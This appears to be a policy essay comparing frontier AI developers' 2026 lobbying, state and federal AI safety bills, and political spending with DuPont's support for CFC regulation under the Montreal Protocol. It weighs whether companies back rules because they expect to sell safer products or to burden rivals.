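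The NYU center calls this argument weak, but the trade groups had identified a real problem. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) supports more outside evaluation, but also finds that much of the necessary expertise and organization does not yet exist. Illinois has allowed about eighteen months to build it. The audit mainly checks whether a company has followed its own safety framework, so a company with a lax framework could pass.

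Google and Meta are longtime members of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, though this does not prove that either company asked the group to fight SB 315. A trade association can oppose a bill without any member having to defend that position in public. DuPont and other CFC producers worked through the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy in a similar way.

By this point the largest developers had few objections to disclosure rules. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports signs of a consensus on requiring companies to adopt and publish safety frameworks. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The next dispute was over whether outsiders should test the developers' models.

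### Massachusetts: outside evaluation every four months

The Massachusetts Senate passed the strictest of the state proposals on 24 July 2026, as one section of a large economic development bill. Independent evaluators would examine each leading developer's frontier models at least once every 120 days. They would look for the potential to cause a catastrophe, meaning at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the state would publish the findings but could not use them to stop a model. The rules would apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, with fines of up to $3 million, according to *马州AI严审令OpenAI不满 Anthropic大力支持* (CFi.CN, 2026).

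Unlike the Illinois auditors, the Massachusetts evaluators could judge a model's dangers without relying on the developer's guidelines. Donnie Fowler, who runs OpenAI's state policy work, compared an Illinois audit to an annual car inspection that checks the brake lights and wipers, and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and putting it back together every few months.

Anthropic called the Massachusetts bill "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country," and the safety groups Encode and Secure AI Project also supported it. OpenAI and Google opposed it. OpenAI said the required independent evaluations would delay cybersecurity models that could protect people from the attacks lawmakers feared. It also wanted states to follow Illinois, arguing that different requirements in each state would cause confusion. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts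 AI Safety Bill*, citing The Information, reports that OpenAI warned against "fragmented oversight" in August letters to lawmakers. Google objected that nobody had set standards for the tests, so developers could not know what results to expect or whether they had complied, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026).

Google's objection is more persuasive than OpenAI's, because evaluators without common standards could reach different conclusions about the same model. OpenAI's fear of delay is harder to assess, because the state would have no power to hold a model back. Any delay would presumably come from preparing for reviews, or from a company's reluctance to release a model just before a bad report.

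All three companies acted in line with the federal plans they had published that summer. In 2023 and 2024, by contrast, OpenAI had called in general terms for much stricter regulation than it was willing to accept in legislation.

OpenAI later gave a different impression of its position. On 9 September, six days after The Information reported its opposition, Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company had supported "independent audits" in the Massachusetts legislation. Both accounts can be accurate, because the Senate text contains an annual compliance audit and the evaluations every 120 days. OpenAI's letters had recommended the Illinois approach, so it could support the audit while lobbying against the evaluations. But the evaluations are what would make Massachusetts stricter than other states, and Lehane did not mention that OpenAI objected to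 them. He acknowledged only a general preference for Congress, rather than the states, to require technical assessments.

The proposal may fail for reasons unrelated to either company's arguments. The House passed a version of the economic development bill without AI provisions, and a committee from both chambers has been trying to reconcile the two versions since 30 July. *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026) reports that they were still negotiating on 3 December. The bill will expire unless both chambers approve a final text by 5 January 2027.

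### OpenAI's four endorsements in September 2026

In the same September post, Lehane announced OpenAI's support for four California bills that had already passed the legislature and were waiting for Newsom's decision:

- SB 813 creates a process for the state to designate independent organizations as qualified to assess AI risks.
- AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state and meet standards of independence and transparency.
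- SB 1119 would require chatbots that act as companions to check users' ages and protect children and teenagers, with parental controls, risk assessments and independent audits.
- AB 1864 would require companies that make synthetic DNA, or sell the equipment for making it, to follow federal screening standards, so that nobody could easily use AI to help build a biological weapon.

Lehane wrote that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of these bills and had reconsidered "in light of the recent jump in capabilities we have seen." He did not say which bills he meant. This is the clearest documented case of a frontier developer changing its position on named bills, and OpenAI gave its reason at the time.

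The change required fairly little of OpenAI, however. It endorsed the bills only after the legislature had passed them, when it could no longer influence their wording and only Newsom could stop them. Three of the four bills place their main duties on assessors, auditors or DNA manufacturers rather than on OpenAI. SB 813 does not require any developer to obtain an assessment, as Kalkar and colleagues point out. The exception, SB 1119, could impose real obligations on ChatGPT, but OpenAI had already introduced some similar protections for teenagers.

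A developer that only wanted to delay regulation would still have had little reason to help create a pool of qualified assessment organizations. Once those organizations exist, lawmakers can more easily require developers to use them, and opponents can no longer argue that nobody is competent to do the work. Lehane presented SB 813 as a way for California to develop rules for a national system while Congress failed to act. He also promised to support serious federal proposals even where OpenAI would have written them differently, but he did not endorse any federal bill by name.

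### Anthropic's leaked federal bill

By then, two proposals for outside testing had appeared in Congress. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft under which CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, would license independent organizations to assess frontier models. The bipartisan FRONTIER AI Act, which followed in July, would require large developers to be assessed every six months by organizations licensed through the Commerce Department.

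On 16 October Politico published a different bill, which Anthropic had been circulating privately among lawmakers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine developers and their models. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have to tell the department within 72 hours. The bill would also preempt some state AI laws.

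Critics objected most to the limits on when the government could act. It could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. A court could then halt the model for 45 days, according to *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026).

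The Massachusetts proposal also includes the figures of 50 people and $1 billion, but would use them to tell evaluators what kinds of disaster to look for. Anthropic's draft would let the government stop a model only if the danger met those thresholds and was imminent. An evaluator might find that a model could help someone build a biological weapon without being able to show that anyone was about to build one.

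The draft was also narrower than Anthropic's June framework because its grounds for blocking a model omitted the use of AI to speed up AI development. Yet Amodei had put that risk at the center of his first essay on pacing, which appeared more than two weeks before Anthropic or its drafters last edited the bill on 29 September.

In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER AI Act, that it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than under existing law, and that, if passed, it could discourage Congress from adopting anything stronger later. Anthropic had a legitimate reason to want clear limits on government power, because in June the administration had used export controls to make it withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. A company can reasonably ask for defined grounds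 and a court's involvement before that happens again, but this does not justify setting the threshold so high.

Anthropic confirmed the draft was its own and told Politico it represented the June framework. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, later said congressional offices had asked what the framework would look like as legislation. He said the draft omitted some things Anthropic wanted, partly because the ideas in Amodei's essay were too new to have been put into legal language. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that lawmakers treat a company's draft as a statement of what it is asking for, so a weak draft lowers the starting point for negotiation.

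Cimino's explanation accounts for the absence of pacing but not for the imminence test, which restricted a power Anthropic had been requesting since June. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company promised to revise the bill within days. The criticism may have contributed to the stronger blocking powers Amodei outlined in his essay of 30 November, but the essay does not commit Anthropic to requesting the same powers in its next draft.

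### Lobbying in 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying between July and September 2026. That was 22% more than in the previous quarter and nearly 60% more than a year earlier, according to Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). The three companies have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

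Older technology companies still spend more on lobbying than OpenAI and Anthropic. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million and Anthropic nearly tripled its own to $3.53 million, while Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, according to *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, digi.no's Norwegian summary of a *Financial Times* report. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter alone (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*), more than OpenAI and Anthropic together had spent in the first half of the year.

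These totals show how much each company cared about federal policy, but not which policies it wanted. The disclosures cover subjects from data centers to government contracts, and a company does not have to state whether it supports or opposes a bill. An advocate of AI regulation told the Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation." Anthropic's lobbying for mandatory testing and its political donations are counterexamples.

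### Rival political committees

Two networks of super PACs spent heavily on the 2026 congressional elections. A super PAC is a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, favors light regulation and a single national standard. Public First, which launched a few months later to oppose it, wants stronger safeguards and generally defends state laws.

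OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million to Leading the Future, though OpenAI itself did not fund it. The committee had announced that the couple would give another $25 million in 2026, but in June Brockman told OpenAI staff that he had no plans to donate more and felt "terrible" about the distraction the group had caused, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). Ten days earlier, OpenAI had said publicly that no outside political group represented its views. A group of OpenAI employees later agreed to give more than $200,000 to a rival committee, the Guardrails Alliance. Altman said that he did not plan to donate to the midterms, though he sympathized with people who wanted to respond to their competitors' spending, according to *OpenAI首席执行官称自己不打算为2026年美国中期选举捐* (Sina Finance, 2026).

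Most of Leading the Future's other large donors are investors. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026) also names the investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway and the AI company Perplexity. In February 2026 the group said it had raised more than $125 million, but its filings showed $50.1 million for 2025. The larger figure may have included pledges, and the Brockmans' second gift never arrived.

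Anthropic, as a company, donated $20 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit at the center of the rival network, on condition that the group use it to educate the public about AI policy and not to influence elections. *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported that Amodei separately gave $1 million of his own money to one of the network's super PACs. The condition limits how the group can use the company's gift, but a group that has its educational work paid for can spend more of its other money on campaigns.

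Public First Action does not publish a list of its donors. By the end of June it said it had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), so Anthropic's disclosed gift was at most a quarter of the total. Brad Carson, who runs the group, told CNBC that employees of OpenAI and Google had also donated.

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) estimates that AI companies, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to political groups by late September. It treats this as one industry's effort to buy favorable policy, but the total combines the two networks' money, some of which they spent against each other.

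They clashed most directly over Bores, who ran in a Democratic congressional primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him, and Public First spent even more to support him. Leading the Future had come to support the final, weaker version of the RAISE Act, but according to CNBC, it opposed Bores largely because he had sought a tougher one. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

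The networks became more cautious after that race. Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to competitive general election contests by late October. The most Leading the Future spent on such a contest was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

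## The view that firms turn when they can sell a safer product

Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont came to support limits on CFCs because it expected to earn more from the chemicals that would replace them. They think the alarm over the ozone hole and the threat of American regulation also mattered, but that the company's commercial interests help explain why it responded to that pressure by asking for a global limit.

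### Why a limit could be profitable

By the mid-1980s CFCs were a poor business. The loss of the American aerosol market had left US producers with excess factory capacity, and inflation-adjusted prices stayed roughly level for more than a decade. DuPont had to give large customers heavy discounts on CFC-11 and CFC-12, the two most common compounds, and cutting its manufacturing costs did not restore its profits. Falkner adds that CFCs earned below-average margins and brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue in 1987, so the company could give them up without endangering the rest of its business.

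The likely replacements for CFCs were hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which do less damage to ozone, and hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine and so do not destroy ozone. Making them required complex chemical engineering and plants that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Few companies could manage that, and each large producer planned to specialize in particular compounds, which would limit competition further. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, the industry expected to sell the substitutes for 5 to 10 times the price of CFC-11 and CFC-12.

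Customers would not pay that much while they could still buy CFCs. Richard Heckert, DuPont's chairman in 1988, later wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive." A limit on CFCs would remove the cheaper option for all customers at once. Refrigerator and air conditioner manufacturers could absorb the higher price fairly easily, because the refrigerant was a small part of each unit's cost. They worried more that a sudden change would make their existing equipment useless.

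A simple calculation shows why DuPont could accept selling much less. Revenue is price multiplied by quantity, so a product that sells at 5 times the old price brings in the same revenue at 20% of the old volume (5 × 0.2 = 1). At 40% of the old volume, revenue doubles (5 × 0.4 = 2). The result depends heavily on the price:

| Price of the substitute, relative to CFCs | Share of old volume that keeps revenue the same | Share that doubles it |
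|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 50% | 100% |
| 3 times | 33% | 67% |
| 5 times | 20% | 40% |
| 10 times | 10% | 20% |

These illustrative figures show revenue, not profit. The substitutes cost more to make, and DuPont had to recover the cost of research and new plants before it made a profit. Price estimates also varied. Dugoua reports that manufacturers in the early 1980s expected substitutes to cost about two to five times more than CFCs. In McSpotlight's trial transcript *Day 011* (1994), a lawyer reads aloud from a plastics industry article that put the cost at up to three times that of CFC-11. At two to three times the old price, DuPont would have had to keep a third to a half of its old volume to maintain its revenue.

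Later production figures suggest that the volumes in the example were realistic. According to AFEAS's *Annual Global Fluorocarbon Production*, a set of industry statistics, companies worldwide made about 313,000 metric tons of HFC-134a and three of the newer HCFCs combined in 2000. That was 29% of the tonnage of the five main CFCs in 1988. At five times the old CFC price, it would have brought in nearly 50% more revenue than the CFCs had. But the comparison covers all producers and twelve years of economic growth, and the price gap did not last. In the mid-1990s, an ICI executive told Chemical Week, in *CFC prices rise above dropping HFC prices, spread should widen*, that HFC-134a had become the cheaper choice in the United States. HFC prices had fallen, while supply limits and a federal tax had made CFCs expensive.

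### Whether DuPont already had the substitutes

Many later accounts assume that DuPont had a finished substitute before the Montreal negotiations, which would easily explain its support for the treaty. Dugoua quotes the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who wrote that American manufacturers had already begun moving to safe alternatives, and a 2002 *New York Times* article that called substitutes "readily available." Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, believed instead that the treaty pushed companies to do research they had previously thought impossible.

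DuPont had a head start on substitutes for CFCs. It spent about $70 million on them in the second half of the 1970s, according to Falkner, and in 1980 it published a list of compounds that could replace CFCs in some uses. It then abandoned the work as the threat of regulation faded. Maxwell and Briscoe write that every candidate had proved too toxic or too expensive to compete with CFCs.

In its 1986 statement, DuPont similarly said that neither the market nor government policy had given companies a reason to commercialize the substitutes or redesign equipment for them. DuPont wanted five years to test the compounds for toxicity and build factories while its customers changed their equipment. One partial substitute, HCFC-22, was already in large-scale production, but it could not simply replace CFC-12 in existing refrigerators.

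DuPont's work on substitutes was still risky when it promised in March 1988 to end CFC production. The Los Angeles Times article *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* reported that HFC-134a, the company's main hope for refrigeration, needed at least five years of safety tests. Steed, the Freon division's environmental manager, said there were no guarantees, because a slight change in a compound could make it much more toxic. DuPont had recently tested a promising replacement for the CFC solvent used in electronics and found that it poisoned laboratory animals. Companies in other countries, including Japan, were also working on substitutes, so DuPont could have helped abolish its own product and then lost the new market to a competitor.

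Dugoua provides the best statistical evidence on whether companies had already developed the substitutes. She searched about 2.6 million American patents and 1.8 million scientific articles for the names of 14 molecules that experts considered the best candidates to replace CFCs. For comparison, she used hazardous air pollutants, such as benzene and formaldehyde, which have similar industrial uses but no connection with ozone. If research on the substitutes rose after 1987 but research on the comparison chemicals did not, the treaty and the rules that followed it would be a plausible cause.

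Her main method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in one group with the change in another. For comparison, she selected the 28 pollutants whose patent or article counts had followed the most similar trend before 1987. Patents that mentioned the substitutes rose by about 400% relative to their earlier average, and articles by about 500%. Before the treaty, there was an average of 5.4 patents per molecule each year, and between 1988 and 1992 there were 21 more than that.

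Many patents mention several of the molecules, so this method counts some patents more than once. Dugoua also treated all 14 molecules as a single unit and compared it with a "synthetic control," a weighted mix of pollutants chosen to match the substitutes' record before the treaty. The estimated increases fell to 135% for patents and 180% for articles. These lower figures are probably better estimates of the size of the effect, though both methods show a large increase starting about two years after the treaty.

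Dugoua also looked for signs that companies had been hiding finished inventions. If they had, patents should have jumped in the months after governments signed the treaty, because a company with a secret substitute would have had a strong reason to patent it before a rival did. She found only a gradual rise over several years. Within weeks of the signing, DuPont and Allied, its largest American competitor, did file a few patents that later inventors cited heavily, which suggests that both had a lead in some areas. But most of their influential patents came between 1989 and 1991.

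This evidence is better at ruling out a secret finished product than at showing what caused the research. The estimates combine the effects of everything that happened after 1987, including the 1988 findings on ozone loss and the stricter London agreement of 1990. Dugoua tested whether consumer pressure could explain the increase in patents, and found that patents also rose for substitutes used only in industrial processes that the public never saw. That makes regulation a more likely cause than consumer demand, but it does not separate the effect of the 1987 treaty from that of later rules.

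DuPont therefore seems to have acted because it expected a lead, before it had a finished substitute. It revived its research in 1986, the same year it first supported a limit. It spent more than $30 million on substitutes in 1988 and more than $45 million in 1989, the largest such effort in the industry. One of its chemists told ACHR News about joining an accelerated search in 1989 (*Still developing environmentally safer refrigerants*). By the end of that year, DuPont researchers had filed 20 patents on HFC refrigerants. World production of HFC-134a was only 189 metric tons in 1990, by AFEAS's count, and passed 100,000 tons in 1997.

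The commercial explanation is weaker on the timing of DuPont's change. CFC margins were already low in the late 1970s, and DuPont had identified possible substitutes by 1980. Yet when the EPA proposed limits that year that would have created a market for them, DuPont fought the proposal. Maxwell and Briscoe's argument can partly account for this, because the limits would have applied only in the United States and left European producers free to keep selling cheap CFCs. If so, DuPont's interest in selling substitutes was not enough by itself. The company also needed a reason to think that limits could cover its foreign rivals, and the ozone hole and the renewed treaty negotiations provided one.

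The schedule DuPont wanted in 1987 raises a further doubt. A company confident of earning more from substitutes should have wanted customers to switch quickly, but DuPont wanted the change to take decades. This is still consistent with a commercial motive, since a slow transition would have let it earn money from its old plants while it finished the new chemicals. But it suggests that DuPont saw the substitutes more as an acceptable future for a threatened business than as an opportunity it was eager to pursue.

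### How the bet turned out

DuPont had expected some customers to leave the CFC business altogether, but it misjudged how many would leave and how fast. The most profitable part of its remaining CFC business was selling CFC-113 to electronics companies, which used it to clean circuit boards. These companies had insisted for years that they could not do without CFC-113, and DuPont planned to develop a replacement that would work in the same equipment.

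They did not wait for it. In 1988 the telephone company AT&T and a smaller firm, Petroferm, announced that a naturally derived cleaner could clean the boards. Other companies turned to water-based cleaning or changed their manufacturing so that the boards no longer needed cleaning. An environmental manager at one large firm told Maxwell and Briscoe that a ban was clearly coming and that it was better to move "at our own pace." According to AFEAS, production of CFC-113 fell from about 251,000 metric tons in 1989 to 48,000 in 1993.

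According to Falkner, electronics companies could give up CFCs easily because cleaning was a small part of the cost of their products, they were used to changing their manufacturing methods, and they did not depend on chemical companies for new technology. European aerosol makers also rejected the industry's proposed substitute, HCFC-22, in favor of hydrocarbons, which were cheaper and did not harm ozone. In Germany, Greenpeace worked with a nearly bankrupt manufacturer to introduce refrigerators cooled by hydrocarbons, and by 1996 these had taken 90% of the country's household market.

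The chemical producers kept most of the rest of the refrigeration market. Large commercial cooling systems continued to use HCFCs and HFCs, American safety rules kept hydrocarbon refrigerators out of the American market, and carmakers adopted HFC-134a for air conditioning. But across all uses, new chemicals replaced a smaller share of CFCs than the industry had hoped. C2ES's *Not-in-Kind Alternatives to High Global Warming HFCs*, a briefing by an environmental policy group, cites one estimate that other technologies, recycling and reduced leaks replaced up to 85% of ozone-depleting substances, though it notes that there is no definitive figure.

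Governments also restricted the substitutes. DuPont had hoped to meet as much as 40% of future demand for CFCs with HCFCs, but these still contained chlorine, and environmental groups wanted to ban many of them. DuPont told Congress in 1990 that refrigeration companies had no adequate alternative yet and that even the possibility of a ban would discourage investment. Congress still limited HCFCs that year and required an eventual phaseout of HCFC-22, the most widely used substitute then in production. A year later DuPont accepted that the most damaging HCFCs needed regulation.

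A 1992 revision of the treaty let builders keep using HCFCs in the air conditioning of large buildings until 2030, largely because American chemical and refrigeration companies had lobbied for it. The main HFCs had no effect on ozone, but they turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and by the 2010s governments were considering limits on them as well.

DuPont's experience weakens the idea that companies back regulation only when they are sure to profit. DuPont could not control what its customers bought once CFCs became scarce, or stop lawmakers from treating its new products as the next problem. Falkner concludes that the CFC industry never found a solution that left everyone better off. This doesn't refute the commercial explanation, which depends on what DuPont expected in 1986 rather than what it eventually earned. But a company can support limits because it expects to profit, and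 later turn out to be wrong.

### What a safer product would be in AI

The AI equivalent of HFC-134a would be a system that does the work of a riskier one, that few companies can supply, and that customers would choose once governments restricted the riskier one. Frontier AI developers sell or could sell several products that fit part of this description.

A better-aligned model is the closest equivalent to DuPont's CFC substitutes. A developer owns the models it trains, and customers will pay for one that reliably does what they ask. But they will do so without any new law, whereas DuPont needed governments to create its market. Customers have little reason to pay extra for protection against rare disasters, because most of the harm would fall on other people, just as refrigerator buyers had little reason to pay extra to protect the ozone layer. A legal requirement could create demand for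 that protection.

A developer might still find this advantage hard to keep. *Position* (2025), which proposes that leading developers release small versions of their models, argues that researchers can use small, openly available models to develop safety methods that also work on large proprietary ones. If so, outsiders could discover and publish many of the important methods. A company could still apply them better than its rivals, since training a large model takes a good deal of unpublished skill, but that skill protects its market position less than a patent on a chemical process would.

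Better alignment also removes only part of the danger. A model that follows instructions could help a malicious user as well as an honest one, and a company could use it to build a more powerful successor. HFC-134a contained no chlorine, so a chemist could confirm from its formula that it could not destroy ozone, but nobody can yet confirm in a comparable way that a model is safe.

Safeguards, such as filters that block requests for help with a biological weapon, address misuse more directly. A developer can keep the design of its safeguards secret. Some business customers may value them because they reduce the chance of an embarrassing or illegal answer, but others will be annoyed when a filter refuses a legitimate request. Safeguards also leave the underlying model in place. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), which argues against restricting open models, points out that the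 developer keeps the full model, which remains far more powerful than any safe service built on it. At the time, OpenAI let the public chat with GPT-4 under tight controls but kept the full model to itself. DuPont could close its CFC plants once it had HFCs to sell, but an AI developer cannot retire the risky model because the safe service runs on it.

Monitoring and security have the same limitation, since they make an existing model safer to run, at additional cost, but do not replace it. Monitoring means watching what models do and stopping them when they misbehave, and security here mainly means preventing the theft of a model. A company could sell monitoring software to other developers or to businesses that use AI agents, and customers with confidential data already have reason to care about security. A law that required these measures would increase demand for them.

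Restricting a powerful model to vetted users looks more like a commercial strategy. A developer could sell its strongest model only to approved customers, such as security teams, and offer everyone else a weaker version. Only the company that controls a model can do this, and approved customers might pay a high price. They would be paying for access to the most capable system, though, not for its safety. The weaker version acts as a substitute for the general public, but approved users receive the risky product itself. If a law required vetting, much of the commercial benefit would come from the burden on rivals that release open-weight models, which anyone can download. That is a different reason for a company to support the law than having a safer product to sell.

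| Candidate | Can a developer own it? | Would customers pay for it? | Does it replace the risky product? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better-aligned models | The model, yes; the methods, only partly | For reliability, yes; for preventing rare disasters, probably not without a law | Partly, because the new model can still be misused |
| Safeguards | Yes, if the design stays secret | Some businesses would; users whose requests are blocked would not | No |
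| Monitoring and security | Yes, as software or a service | Some businesses would | No |
| Access for vetted users | Yes | Yes, but for capability | Only for people who receive the weaker version |

Anthropic's stated strategy conflicts with the idea of owning a safer product. In the second of his essays on pacing, Amodei describes a "race to the top," in which Anthropic publishes its safety methods so that other companies can adopt them. He argues that responsible practices also attract talented employees. When people join Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He believes customers sometimes exert similar pressure, but his main example is recruitment.

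If competitors copy Anthropic's safety methods, the company cannot charge more for having them. DuPont and the other large chemical producers kept control of the technology for their substitutes. But in late 1987 and early 1988, thirteen CFC producers began pooling their research on the toxicity and environmental effects of possible substitutes, while competing fiercely over the products. Publishing AI safety methods resembles this shared research more than it resembles DuPont's sale of HFCs. A company can share such work and still keep its commercial lead, which comes from the model.

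Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue, or much of its lead, for the sake of its mission. If that is accurate, it counts against a purely commercial explanation of the company's behavior, although a reputation for safety could make up for some of the loss by attracting better recruits and more trusting customers. He also admits that commercial competition can drive companies to neglect safety. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) emphasizes that companies racing to develop more capable systems may sacrifice safety for the next product. Publishing a safety method makes it easier for a competitor to adopt, but the competitor still needs time and computing power to use it, and may still be tempted to release a model sooner without it.

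A law could still turn better safety work into a commercial lead. Under the proposals that OpenAI and Anthropic published in November 2026, developers would need adequate safeguards before their models passed certain capability thresholds. A company that met the requirement first could sell a more capable model while others waited. Its safety work would then be valuable in much the same way as DuPont's research on substitutes, though it would let the company sell a more powerful product rather than replace a dangerous one. *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat*, an essay critical of Anthropic's June framework, makes the related argument that the safety teams, evaluators and lawyers Anthropic already pays for would become a legal condition of competing with it.

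DuPont's example also shows that a developer could support regulation before it has a safer system, as long as it believes it can meet the new standard before its competitors. This explanation is hard to test because almost any leading company can believe that about itself. Stronger evidence would be a developer that asked lawmakers to require a particular safety technique and then refused to share it. The main federal plans from AI developers in 2026 called for tests, audits and limits, and none would have required a technique that only one company could supply.

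## The view that firms back limits that raise prices or burden rivals

A company can also profit from regulation when it has nothing safer to sell. A legal cap on output makes a product scarce, so companies that already hold the right to make it can charge more. Rules that are expensive to follow can help a large company, because it spreads the cost over more sales than a small rival can. CFC producers had reason to expect both effects. Critics argue that Anthropic and OpenAI want regulation for similar reasons.

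### Free permits for a scarce product

In August 1988 the EPA decided to enforce the Montreal Protocol's limits with tradable permits, which it would give free to the five American CFC producers and several importers in proportion to their 1986 output. Economists at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law, supported the trading but not the giveaway. In *Comments of the Staff of the Bureau of Economics* (1988), they warned that free permits could be a "windfall," a valuable right for which the government received nothing.

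The extra profit from holding such a right is called a quota rent. Suppose a pound of CFCs sells for 70 cents and costs 60 cents to make, so the producer earns 10 cents. If a cap halves the producer's output, a price of 80 cents restores its old profit, and a price of $1 doubles it. These figures are hypothetical and ignore the cost of idle factories, but they show why a cap could appeal to a low-margin business like CFCs, where a fairly small price increase makes up for a large loss of sales.

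DuPont stood to gain the most, with an allotment of about 139 million kilograms a year, or 46% of the total. Every extra 10 cents a pound would have brought in roughly $31 million a year at full production, about what it spent on research into substitutes in 1988. Some people opposed auctioning the permits because they thought producers needed the windfall to pay for this research. The FTC staff replied that a company can use its own cash or borrow to fund any product it expects to be profitable. DuPont certainly could, since CFCs were a small part of its business.

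The staff did not assume that every producer would gain. A cap could hurt a company whose costs per pound rose sharply at lower volumes, or one that could not use its factories for anything else. Producers also could not raise prices much if customers would respond by giving up CFCs. The staff had no information on whether these conditions applied. Electronics companies quickly moved away from CFC-113, which suggests that the last condition did apply in one of DuPont's most profitable markets.

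The staff recommended auctioning the permits, which would give the government their full value. If permits were free, the staff expected companies to lobby for a larger share, in some cases spending as much as the permits were worth, with no benefit to the public. They also worried that the large producers would hoard permits to keep prices high. A producer that found a way to do without CFCs would reduce demand for permits and so lower the value of the ones it had received for free. The staff thought this would weaken the incentive to innovate but not remove it, because the producer could sell its spare permits and would still fear being overtaken by a competitor.

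Quota rents explain DuPont's support for a limit in 1986 better than its promise in March 1988 to stop making CFCs. The EPA published its proposed rule fifteen months after DuPont first supported a limit, and was still considering auctions and fees in August 1988, so DuPont could not have counted on free permits. But it could expect a cap near current output to raise prices as demand grew, and it wanted that kind of cap. The 1988 promise is harder to explain because a company that makes no CFCs earns no rent on them. The promise had no deadline, however, so DuPont could have collected the rent for years before it stopped.

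Congress soon took back part of the gain by passing a tax on eight ozone-depleting chemicals in 1989, according to *CFC Phaseout*, a summary by the Institute for Local Self-Reliance, an American advocacy group. The rate for CFCs in 1990 and 1991 was $1.37 a pound, about twice the price of the product. The tax raised $360 million in 1990 and more than $1 billion in 1994, after Congress increased the rate and added more chemicals.

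When permits fix the quantity for sale, buyers already pay the most they will for that quantity, so producers absorb a small tax out of their scarcity rent. A tax larger than the rent raises the price and reduces sales below the cap. The CFC tax was twice the price of the product, so it was probably larger than the rent, in which case customers paid much of it. Congress did protect American manufacturers from foreign competition, though, by applying the tax to imports, including goods made with CFCs, and refunding it on exports.

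### The burden on small CFC producers

Every American producer faced the same percentage cut, but the small ones were less able to afford research on substitutes, and even less able to afford new factories. DuPont's 1988 research on substitutes cost about 22 cents for each kilogram of CFCs in its allotment. The smallest of the five American producers had an allotment of about 13 million kilograms, so the same research program would have cost it $2.23 a kilogram, well above the price of the CFCs.

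This burden was lighter because producers shared the cost of toxicity testing and a small company could sell its permits if it left the business. The auction that the FTC staff proposed would have taken away that compensation, so it was better for taxpayers but worse for small producers. The calculation also covers only the cost of competing with DuPont, most of which a small company could avoid by leaving the market. Leaving would end the company's future in refrigerants, but it would not necessarily lose much money.

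The cost of complying with the cap depended on how the EPA wrote the rules. The agency had considered "engineering controls," under which it would set a quota for each factory or company and approve its technical plan for meeting it. The EPA estimated that these controls would cost industry $227 million at first and $122 million a year afterward. Permits, fees or auctions would cost at most $1.9 million at first and $23.6 million a year. The FTC staff objected that engineering controls would also keep out new competitors, who would have no easy way to acquire production rights.

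Most of the AI proposals resemble engineering controls more than permits. Developers would have to document their safety plans and submit their models to outside assessors, but no government would hand out a fixed number of rights to sell AI. A new company could enter the market if it passed the tests. The proposals would so create few quota rents, and the argument about AI has mostly been about the cost of compliance.

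### David Sacks and the cost of compliance

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called Amodei's legislative outline of 30 November obvious regulatory capture. "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb," he wrote in a post quoted by VandeHei and Allen. He said this was especially true of a company that sells a single family of models. He thought the rules could not work for the many small custom models that businesses were building for their own use.

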